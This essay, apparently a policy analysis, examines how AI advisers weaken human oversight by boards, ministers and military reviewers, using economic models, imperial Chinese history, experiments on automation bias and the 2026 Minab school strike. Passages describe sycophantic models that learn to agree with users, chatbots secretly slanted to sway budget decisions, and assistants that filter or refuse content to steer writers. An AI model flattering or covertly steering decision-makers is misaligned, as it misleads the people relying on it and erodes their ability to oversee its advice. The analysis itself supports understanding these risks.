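Before AI, a chief executive who is stuck can stay silent and keep her job, or ask the board for help and risk losing it. She asks only if the level of monitoring is at most h × w / J, where w is her bonus and J is what keeping the job is worth to her. With the values Ferreira and Li use in their charts (h = 0.6, w = 0.04, J = 0.048), this limit is 0.50. Shareholders would like the board to monitor more closely, but above the limit she would hide her problems from it.

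AI makes silence more attractive to the chief executive, since she can now ask it for advice and perhaps still earn the bonus. The limit becomes (h − k) × w / J. With k at 0.2, shareholders do best to cut monitoring to 0.28. The bonus also falls, from 0.040 to 0.033, because she needs less pay to make an effort when her job is safer. She is no better off, and the company is worse off because it keeps weak chief executives longer.

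If the board monitored the executive as closely as before, she would consult it less once she had the AI. The shareholders foresee this and reduce the board's monitoring until she consults it as often as she used to. The AI's availability therefore weakens the board's supervision of her even if she never uses the AI in place of the board's advice. An outsider who counted board consultations would see no change.

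AI that improves the chief executive's own judgement is better for the company, since she gets more deals right, but it still weakens monitoring. Her effort now succeeds more often, so shareholders can motivate her with a smaller bonus, which gives her less reason to risk asking for help. If AI raises her problem-solving ability by half, on top of the earlier change, monitoring falls to 0.23.

Giving the board AI raises monitoring only if the board's lead over the chief executive's AI as an adviser grows substantially. In the case where monitoring is 0.28, if AI raises the board's success rate from 0.6 to 0.7, monitoring recovers to 0.35. But if the chief executive's AI also improves by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.3, monitoring ends up at 0.26, lower than before either improved. Ferreira, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), thinks the lead is unlikely to grow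 that much because chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors work part-time.

In this model, giving directors AI that uncovers problems by itself doesn't help either. Pay and monitoring already give the executive enough reason to report a problem, so the board learns nothing from the AI that she wouldn't have reported.

The model's numbers don't apply to a ministry, where a minister can seldom adjust an official's bonus or dismiss him at will, but officials face the same temptation to consult an AI instead of a superior. A budget official who doubts his forecast for the north used to have to admit it to someone, and now he can ask a chatbot in private. In the model, a company keeps its chief executive sharing doubts with the board by making the board more lenient. If a ministry makes no such adjustment, the minister may stop hearing about doubts. The model also assumes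 that the board gives better advice than the AI. That may not last, and once it stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to ask the board.

### What the models leave out

The people in both models calculate correctly. Real reviewers also accept recommendations out of habit or fatigue, so they would check even less. Pride can instead lead people to reject good recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who lose standing when others see them relying on AI. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and avoiding that loss matters as much to a worker as ten percentage points of accuracy. If she is 75% sure of her own answer, she will keep it, although the AI's answer is more likely to be right. A minister who fears bad press for relying on AI might override good advice for the same reason.

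The law could penalize careless approval, but the arithmetic suggests that penalties alone have a modest effect on someone who trusts her adviser. In the earlier example, the superior's loss of 1 for approving an unsuitable plan could equally be a fine. A fine as large as the whole benefit of a good decision raised her checking only from about 0.10 to 0.15, because she thought she would hardly ever have to pay it.

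The most serious omission in Aghion and Tirole's case is learning over time. A superior who overrates her adviser should eventually notice, but it could take her a long time. If she can discover an unsuitable proposal only by investigating, her chance of discovering one is 0.0975 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 3.7% per decision. On average, someone who approves one purchase a day would catch the first in about a month, while a minister with one budget a year would take 27 years. Maćkowiak and colleagues similarly expect rational inattention to fit repeated decisions better than new, one-off ones, where people have had no chance to learn what deserves their attention. Ministers may therefore check too much or too little.

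The superior also has options between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if she fears a particular harmful project, she can withhold approval until the adviser proves that its proposal isn't that one, provided she can verify the proof. For example, an uninformed minister could refuse any budget that lacks evidence that no region loses its only emergency ward. She would be exercising her authority without needing to understand the rest of the plan.

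### When less checking is efficient

When the adviser really is better, the superior can gain by checking less. If α and e are both 0.95 and a rule forces her to keep checking at the old level of 0.75, her payoff is 0.69, compared with 0.91 if she chooses how much to check. Her payoff is lower under the rule because she wastes time checking plans that are nearly always right.

The argument is sound as long as she is right about α and bears the consequences herself, but a minister often doesn't bear them. If she skips reading the forecast, she saves an evening, but an error in it can give the wrong budget to a region she will never visit. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this split between workers who do the checking and institutions that live with the results. In its model, the gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so an improvement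 from 90% to 99% accuracy removes nine-tenths of the gain, while checking takes as much effort as before. Workers can switch abruptly from doing the task themselves to passing on unchecked output. This may be best for them but bad for the institution, even without bias or carelessness.

A good adviser can also lead the people who would otherwise find its mistakes to put in less work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model, alongside a human subordinate who may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI usually decides. In the simplest version, if the staff's preferred projects give the organisation 90% of the possible benefit, it gets that 90% without AI. With an AI that has the final say and finds the best project 30% of the time, it gets only 74%, because the staff put in less work. The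 AI has to find the best project about 89% of the time for the organisation to do as well as it did without AI.

Past that point, the efficiency argument is stronger in Athey and colleagues' model, and they would give the right to decide to a perfect AI that shares the organisation's aims. Today's systems may well be capable enough on many questions, but a minister can't tell from their performance whether they share her aims.

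## How preparing the options shapes the decision

A minister can check every page of a proposal and still end up with a policy she wouldn't have chosen, because somebody else decided what to propose. This power over which options reach the decision-maker, in what order and in what form, is called agenda control. Most of the theory comes from the study of referendums and legislatures, and there is a long record of its use in imperial China.

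### Take it or leave it

In many US states, voters approve or reject a school budget that local officials have written. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this arrangement. In the model, the officials make one proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a legal fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The officials know what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible.

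Suppose, for simplicity, that a single decider must either accept a proposed spending level between 0 and 100 or keep the current level of 20. She would like 50, and the proposer would like 100. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, 80 is no worse for her than 20, because both are 30 away from her ideal. The proposer therefore asks for 80, and she accepts. (The model assumes that she says yes when she is indifferent. Otherwise the proposer would ask for 79.) She would prefer any figure between 20 and 80, but the proposer doesn't offer her one.

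A person's power to veto a proposal guarantees only that she ends up no worse off than under the fallback, which is what happens if she vetoes it. The worse the fallback is for her, the more the proposer can get.

| Fallback | What she accepts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 35 | 35 to 65 | 65 |
| 50 | Only 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60, because she refuses any increase |

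Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a price they all consider too high. Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their spending from nothing, could similarly strengthen the agencies, because a legislature that refused an agency's figure would have to leave a programme it values unfunded.

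They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, which could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on what each district had spent in 1916. The model predicts that districts with a low 1916 figure now spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback. If proposals had to compete, the fallback shouldn't matter.

Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The proposer's advantage disappears if the decider can amend the figure to 50, or if a rival can offer 50. Agenda control also does little harm when the two sides nearly agree, since a proposer who wants 55 asks for 55.

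A minister whose options come from an AI system can usually avoid a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because she can ask for another plan and get it within minutes. But she may rely on the system to predict what will happen if she refuses. Suppose the fallback is 20, but she believes from her briefing that it is 10. She will then accept anything up to 90. A plan at 90 is 40 away from her ideal of 50, while refusing would have left her only 30 away. Romer and Rosenthal exclude such mistakes by assuming that everyone has full information. Lupia (1992) drops that assumption but still supposes that voters know the status quo better than the proposal. A minister who learns about her own hospitals only from the system may not know the status quo that well. Lupia's voters can also hear credible endorsements, and a minister can similarly ask which hospitals and unions support the plan.

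### Proposals that change after each vote

A proposer who faces a group can sometimes do even better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can revise the plan after every vote. In each round, the group votes between the current plan and a new one, and the winner becomes the current plan. The winner of the last round takes effect. In a version of the paper's example, three ministers choose among four plans, one of which, Z, is the existing policy.

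| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer (no vote) | W | X | Y | Z |
| Minister A | Z | W | X | Y |
| Minister B | X | Y | Z | W |
| Minister C | Y | Z | W | X |

All three ministers prefer Z to W, but the proposer gets W if she has three rounds. She offers Y against Z, then X against Y, then W against X. Short-sighted ministers would pass each plan because two of the three prefer it to the one before.

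Ministers who look ahead still end up with W. If they rejected Y in the first round, the proposer would use the remaining two rounds to reach X. Ministers A and C prefer W to X, so they vote yes every time. Both would rather keep Z, but they can't count on that, because B and C would abandon it for Y in the last round. If the proposer had to announce her whole sequence in advance, far-sighted ministers could hold her to X, but she gets W because she is free to revise it.

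Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gets her favourite plan, whatever the starting point, under these conditions:

- Several people vote. A single minister with a consistent ranking would never let the result fall below Z, so the simpler take-it-or-leave-it model fits her better.
- For every plan except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. This fails when the dispute is about one quantity, such as total spending. It almost always holds when a policy has three or more separate dimensions. It also holds when the proposer can add payments to the package and no voter has a veto.
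- There are enough rounds before a fixed deadline. Three are enough when the proposer can use payments and a simple majority decides. Other researchers have found that a proposer has much less power when the group can reopen the question forever.

Dividing 6 billion euros among 40 hospital regions meets the condition on preferences, because the proposer can always take money from one region and spread it among the others. If a board of regional directors voted on the division, whoever controlled the drafting system could in theory get any split they wanted. In practice, directors make pacts, demand their own options and hide what they would accept. Evidence from real legislatures also shows weaker control than the theorem predicts. Ali and colleagues cite findings that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence, but this is far less than dictatorial power. AI could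 bring practice somewhat closer to the theory, since a system can produce a fully costed revision minutes after each vote.

### The emperor's secretaries

These models assume that the decider understands the material she is given. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) looks at how rulers lost that understanding. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the power to govern, which depends on the capacity to process information. The distinction resembles the one between formal and real authority, but Niu emphasizes paperwork more. Chinese emperors had the final say over a territory they couldn't observe, and they received more documents than they could read. Niu matches each of three episodes to a part of an AI advisory system.

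Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor in the third century BC, was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would resist him. He brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse, and Zhao later prosecuted those who said it was a deer. The emperor could still give orders, but his officials had learned that they could be punished for contradicting the chancellor.

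Niu compares this with training on human ratings, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. People often prefer agreement, so models can learn to support a user's mistaken view. The comparison is loose, because Zhao made officials deny what the emperor could see for himself, while an agreeable model repeats what a minister already believes. But in both cases honest correction is penalized, and the decision-maker hears less of it.

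After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors found the civil service too slow for military orders and sent them through palace eunuchs instead. These commissioners, the *shumishi*, began as messengers and came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence his decisions this way without falsifying anything. If a report of famine arrived after he had approved a campaign, for example, it couldn't affect that decision.

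Niu's modern counterpart is retrieval, the step in which a system searches an archive before it writes an answer. The software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, then passes on only the documents that most closely match the question. If a ministry has 50,000 documents and the system passes on 20, a warning in unusual wording may rank 21st and be left out, and the official won't know it exists.

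Britain has already used AI to organise evidence on this scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. By the government's account, this took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At one response a minute, they could have read 1,320 responses, or under 3% of the total. That may be enough to find the common themes, but the experts could easily miss an objection that only three engineers raised.

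The Ming case is closest to a minister with a finished plan. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, but then had more papers than he could answer. The grand secretaries eventually began attaching a slip with a draft reply to each paper. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own, and according to the official Ming history, he approved whatever they proposed.

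Approving a draft takes less effort than replacing it, which explains much of this. Suppose an emperor has 60 papers and ten hours, and needs a minute to approve a draft but an hour to replace one. He can replace at most nine. Employees who only proofread AI drafts, as the US Transportation Department planned for its regulations, would face the same imbalance. A minister with her own access to AI can replace a draft with much less effort than the emperor could, but she has difficulty knowing when a different draft is worth asking for.

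Niu proposes remedies for these weaknesses. Systems would record which retrieved documents they left out and why. High-stakes approvals would involve a delay and written reasons. Each recommendation would come with a case against it, and a team independent of the developers could block a system's release. These measures all take time, which Niu accepts as necessary for keeping control.

### Fewer recorded failures

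Niu also tests whether digital administration keeps failures out of public view, using data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The data combine the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures, with a United Nations index of online government services that runs from 0 to 1. Within a country, a 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year.

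This estimate is imprecise (a coefficient of −1.00 with a standard error of 0.50). A second method gave a result that just passed the usual test of significance, but it could use only six of the countries, because the database had either an incident every year or none in the other four. The index showed no clear relation to the number of incidents per inhabitant.

Even a precise result wouldn't show that authority had moved. Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish a government that causes less harm from one whose harm goes unreported. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that harm can build up for years in digitally advanced states before much of it becomes public. These cases can't establish how often this happens, because only harm that eventually became public can be studied.

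A more basic problem is that the data doesn't record who made a decision. The incident database includes failures of private companies' products, and a government can put every form online without asking AI for advice. Recorded incidents could fall from ten to four whether ministers rejected every AI recommendation that year or approved them all.

### How ministers resisted their officials

Ministers depended on other people's drafts long before AI. The sociologist Max Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Richard Crossman, who became Britain's housing minister in 1964, wrote in his diaries that notes suggesting what he should do arrived in his in-tray all day. He realised that his civil servants had already argued in private over which decision to steer him towards.

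Some leaders set up rival advisers. In *Presidential Power*, the political scientist Richard Neustadt described how an aide to Franklin Roosevelt would spend days digging up the facts on a complicated matter, only to find that the president already knew them, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt had other sources and let his staff know it.

French ministers bring in a *cabinet* of personal advisers who owe their jobs to the minister. A private office staffed by the department helps a minister less. Crossman came to see his as the department's way of keeping watch on him.

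Outside inquiries can force officials to hand over documents, but they are slow. The royal commission on Robodebt reported in 2023, more than three years after the government stopped raising debts by the scheme's main method.

These arrangements gave a minister information or proposals that hadn't passed through the department, without making her an expert. A rival who can offer 50 when the department offers 80 does much the same.

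### A drafter with no career to protect

Ministers are familiar with their officials' interests. They expect the defence staff to want more money for defence, for example, and can allow for that. An AI system has no department to defend or promotion to earn, but any budget it drafts still gives some priorities more weight than others, and ministers may find that weighting harder to anticipate.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models from different companies to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany, six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions 15% of the budget in Spain and 14% in Germany, while European governments typically spend 40% to 45% on them. The models gave housing about four times its usual share.

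The way the request was set up may explain much of these gaps, so they don't prove that the models undervalue pensioners. The instructions split the budget into 72 lines, five for pensions and seven for housing, so an even split would have given pensions 7% and housing 10%. The list also included education and the environment, which the comparison figures leave out, and the description of Spain mentioned a housing crisis. An official who chooses the headings of a spreadsheet could shift billions in the same way without meaning to.

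The choice of AI supplier also mattered. For Spain, Anthropic's Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions and OpenAI's GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, a difference of 69 billion dollars on a budget of 390 billion. Newer models may answer differently, but a ministry that switched suppliers could still change its starting point without any minister asking for it.

If every office uses the same model, a minister also loses some of the protection that rival advisers gave her. Suppose five departments review a plan and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the flaw in about one of every 3,000 flawed plans, but if they all rely on one model and repeat its mistakes, they will miss it in one of every five. Buying models from several companies may help less than it appears to. In Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's experiment, the two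 models with the most similar budgets were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026) raises a similar concern about officials who ask chatbots the same questions in the same way. Senior staff may mistake the matching answers for a consensus and pass them to a minister. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, also found the opposite problem, conflicting answers, when it asked chatbots for evidence-based advice addressed to a named politician. In one case, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, though this didn't happen in every test. Where it does happen, two ministers in a coalition could each receive a briefing that the evidence is on their side.

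Outsiders can rarely find out what ministers ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day using them to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

### Experiments on summaries and drafts

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a budget decision. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant wrote a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to favour liberal or conservative positions.

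In one experiment, participants divided a budget, discussed it with a politically slanted chatbot, and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, with a deliberately strong slant. But the chatbot influenced participants without controlling their options, since they had already written their own budgets and could submit any division they liked.

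Milder material has smaller effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they slanted. Summaries stressing harms also reduced support for related policies by nearly as much, while those stressing benefits had no clear effect. The summary's position mattered less than its content. Putting it at the top of the page instead of the middle changed attitudes a little more but made no detectable difference to policy support.

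*Reactive Writers* (2026) comes closer to agenda control. Participants wrote with an assistant that suggested opinionated text as they typed. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. The study doesn't establish cause and effect, and its findings may not apply to an assistant without a slant. An assistant can also narrow the choice by refusing requests. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), on political writing in Sweden's 2026 election, notes that a system may write a policy discussion but refuse to write a short persuasive post on the same subject.

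AI can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared 41,331 summaries from three browsers with the original articles, drawn equally from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries were mostly accurate and less politically biased than the articles. A minister who reads them may well get a fairer account than from her usual newspaper. However, the researchers chose the articles, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when an AI system chooses them.

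Experiments on real officials are much scarcer, although many officials now use these tools. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). A randomised trial with 94 Sri Lankan officials who write or review policy documents was due to start in August 2026. Its organisers had planned to examine the documents as well, but dropped that measure shortly before the start date (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). They will now record the officials' attitudes, their reported practice and how much they use the AI platform, none of which can show whether the platform changed a policy.

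## How people review recommendations, and what speed and volume do to review

People who review a machine's advice sometimes follow it too readily or distrust it too much. Researchers have documented both habits, mostly in operating tasks and in short experiments with students or members of the public. There is less evidence about managers and almost none about ministers. The amount a person has to review also affects the review. In 2026 the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day and maintained that people made every final decision.

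### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means following a machine instead of looking for evidence. It leads to omission errors, where the operator misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where she follows wrong advice.

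Both errors could happen in the invented health ministry. The minister makes an omission error if the system overlooks a hospital that closed in March and she doesn't ask about it. She makes a commission error if she signs a recommendation to close a ward that a region needs. The omission is harder to guard against because nothing in the recommendation prompts her to ask about the hospital.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Teams were susceptible too, so a second signature on a budget is less of a safeguard than it seems.

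They explain both problems largely by attention. On that account, even a sceptical reviewer can miss an error because she has other tasks to do. A minister with a free week to review one file should do better than a pilot in a busy cockpit, but few ministers have only one file to review. The experiments also used older decision aids, which did not write fluent arguments for their advice. A written argument gives a reviewer more to test but also more to be persuaded by, and research from 2010 can't show which effect is larger.

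More recent experiments try to separate justified from unjustified trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer who accepts everything also scores 90. Another reviewer overrules five wrong answers and ten right ones. She catches half of the system's errors and looks much more independent, but scores 85.

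Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured reliance in this way. Of these, 20 tested novices and 20 used a sequential design, in which people typically give their own answer, see the AI's and then answer again. A minister who receives a finished plan has usually not written down her own answer first, so she has less to compare the plan with than the participants did. These studies may therefore overstate how well review works in her office.

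### Executives and the price of Nvidia

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Each participant looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone submitted a revised forecast.

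| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in the forecast | Up $5.11 | Down $2.20 |
| Accuracy, compared with their first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts with decimals, a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored every forecast against the same price on the same day. If Nvidia had jumped that month, the ChatGPT group's upward revisions would have looked well advised. The changes in optimism and precision are better evidence, since they don't depend on the share price.

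The design also can't separate the effect of consulting ChatGPT from the effect of not having a conversation, because no group reconsidered its forecast alone or used both sources. The model was older and lacked live market data.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the ChatGPT group's optimism, including the authority of ChatGPT's detailed and confident answers. A simpler explanation is that the advice itself was biased. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models extend recent price trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. An executive who simply passed on such advice would have shown the same two faults.

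On this reading, the executives failed to correct for a slant they couldn't have known about. The peer groups could draw on other people's doubts. A board might lose that benefit if every director asks the same chatbot before they discuss a forecast, though the experiment didn't test this.

### The City Manager Game

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured more exactly how far people move towards advice. In its City Manager Game, 69 participants on a university course forecast municipal matters, such as how many applications a grant programme would attract. In each of 32 rounds they made a first forecast, could see one or two recommendations, and then made a final forecast. The recommendations were labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

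When participants saw only the city's system, they gave its recommendation a weight of 0.65, so someone who first guessed 400 and then saw a recommendation of 500 would end up, on average, at 465. The weight was 0.55 for both the personal assistant and the human expert, but the margins of error were wide. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the shifts person by person instead, the order reversed, with 0.44 for the human expert and 0.38 for the city's system. The game's results are therefore not good evidence that people trust a number more or less because it comes from an AI.

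With both AI systems on the screen, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. Average errors fell by 34% to 41% from first to final forecasts across the three parts of the game. Every round included advice, so some of that improvement may have come from participants reconsidering their first forecasts.

The participants didn't simply accept the advice, but people who always discount advice by about the same amount are easy to steer. Suppose an adviser wants a minister to settle on 500, knows that the minister's own guess is 400, and expects her to ask a chatbot that will give 450. With the weights from the game, the adviser can get her to exactly 500 by recommending 632. If she doesn't ask the chatbot and gives the adviser's figure the single-source weight of 0.65, she ends up at 551.

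In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser that knows the weights and can predict the chatbot's answer gets exactly what it wants from a person who always or never consults the chatbot. It falls short only when it can't tell whether the person will consult the chatbot. A minister who checks with other sources unpredictably, as Franklin Roosevelt did with his aides, is harder to manage than one with a fixed routine.

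Small obstacles also reduced how often people got a second opinion. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Many of those who didn't obtain it with the longer codes had tried but run out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds, and three obtained it every time. The tasks and their order changed along with the codes, so the longer codes may not explain the whole drop.

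The game leaves out an important constraint on high-level decisions, because participants could move two-thirds of the way towards a recommendation. If a minister can only approve or refuse a plan, her doubts have no effect unless they are strong enough to make her refuse it.

### When people distrust the algorithm

Under-reliance is as well documented as over-reliance. Liu and Sinchaisri cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly.

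Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019, which they named algorithm appreciation. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

People tend to reject a machine's advice when they have watched it fail, when they are confident in their own ability, or when using it means giving up all control over the answer. They tend to accept too much of it when they are busy, believe the machine is better than they are, and haven't seen it go wrong.

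An experienced minister partly fits the first description, since she is probably confident and may dislike recommendations she can only accept or reject. But a bad budget may not show its effects for years, so she will rarely see the system fail. One public scandal could suddenly lead her to refuse good advice for the rest of her term. So her attitude may depend more on which failures reach the newspapers than on how often the system is wrong.

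It is also easier for someone with few decisions to make to act on distrust. Rejecting a recommendation means finding an alternative, and a reviewer with 300 cases in the queue has no time to do that often, even if she distrusts the machine.

### Minutes per decision

The average time available for each review is the reviewers' combined reviewing time divided by the number of items. Ten people who each review for six hours a day have 3,600 minutes a day combined.

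| Items a day | Average time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 hours |
| 120 | 30 minutes |
| 600 | 6 minutes |
| 3,600 | 1 minute |
| 10,800 | 20 seconds |

If a proper check takes 30 minutes, a team with 60 hours of reviewing time a day can do 120 checks. If 600 items arrive in a day, the team can check a fifth of them properly or skim them all. If two people must check every item separately, the time available for each check halves.

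AI can increase the number of items to review much faster than an organisation can cut or hire reviewers. The US Transportation Department had lost about 7% of its staff by the time it planned to draft regulations with Gemini. A 7% cut in the staff who check drafts would reduce the review time available for each rule by 7%, whereas tripling the number of drafts would reduce it by two-thirds.

Some tasks don't need a separate review of each item. The British experts who checked the Consult tool's themes had an average of about 1.6 seconds per response, which would be alarmingly little time for reviewing an asylum claim.

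### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It can list possible targets by type, rank them by importance and suggest which unit should attack with which weapon. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

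*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets came under attack within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited by Klare. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

Many people can review targets at once, so each review can last longer than those intervals. If 10 people had each spent 12 hours reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, they would have had about seven minutes for each one. Fifty people would have had 36 minutes, and 200 people would have had almost two and a half hours. The military hasn't published the number of reviewers. Staff could also have reviewed many of the first day's targets in the preceding weeks, when no missiles were in the air.

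Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes him. What such a decision involves is less clear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* sets out the planning process in six steps:

1. A commander asks for targeting options.
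2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with lists of places not to strike, such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences of different strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units.

Only the second step establishes what is at a given location. The lawyer, the planners and the commander all depend on that finding. If the database lists a school as a barracks, each of them can work carefully and still approve an attack on a school.

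Target vetting, a further safeguard, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. This step is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A commander must distinguish military from civilian objects when deciding whether to strike, but can apparently make that decision without anyone having vetted the target.

Accounts also differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't itself recommend targets. Those other parts could have produced the list without Claude.

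### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found that two American cruise missiles had hit the building, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts put the toll at 175 or more. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings. Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

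Outdated records are the best-supported cause. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and a fence was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One, citing the *New York Times*. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to US press reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating that database, according to The Decoder.

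A second explanation is that nobody made the checks that could have caught the error. It is unclear whether Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had the target vetted. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg report, Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command had earlier cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

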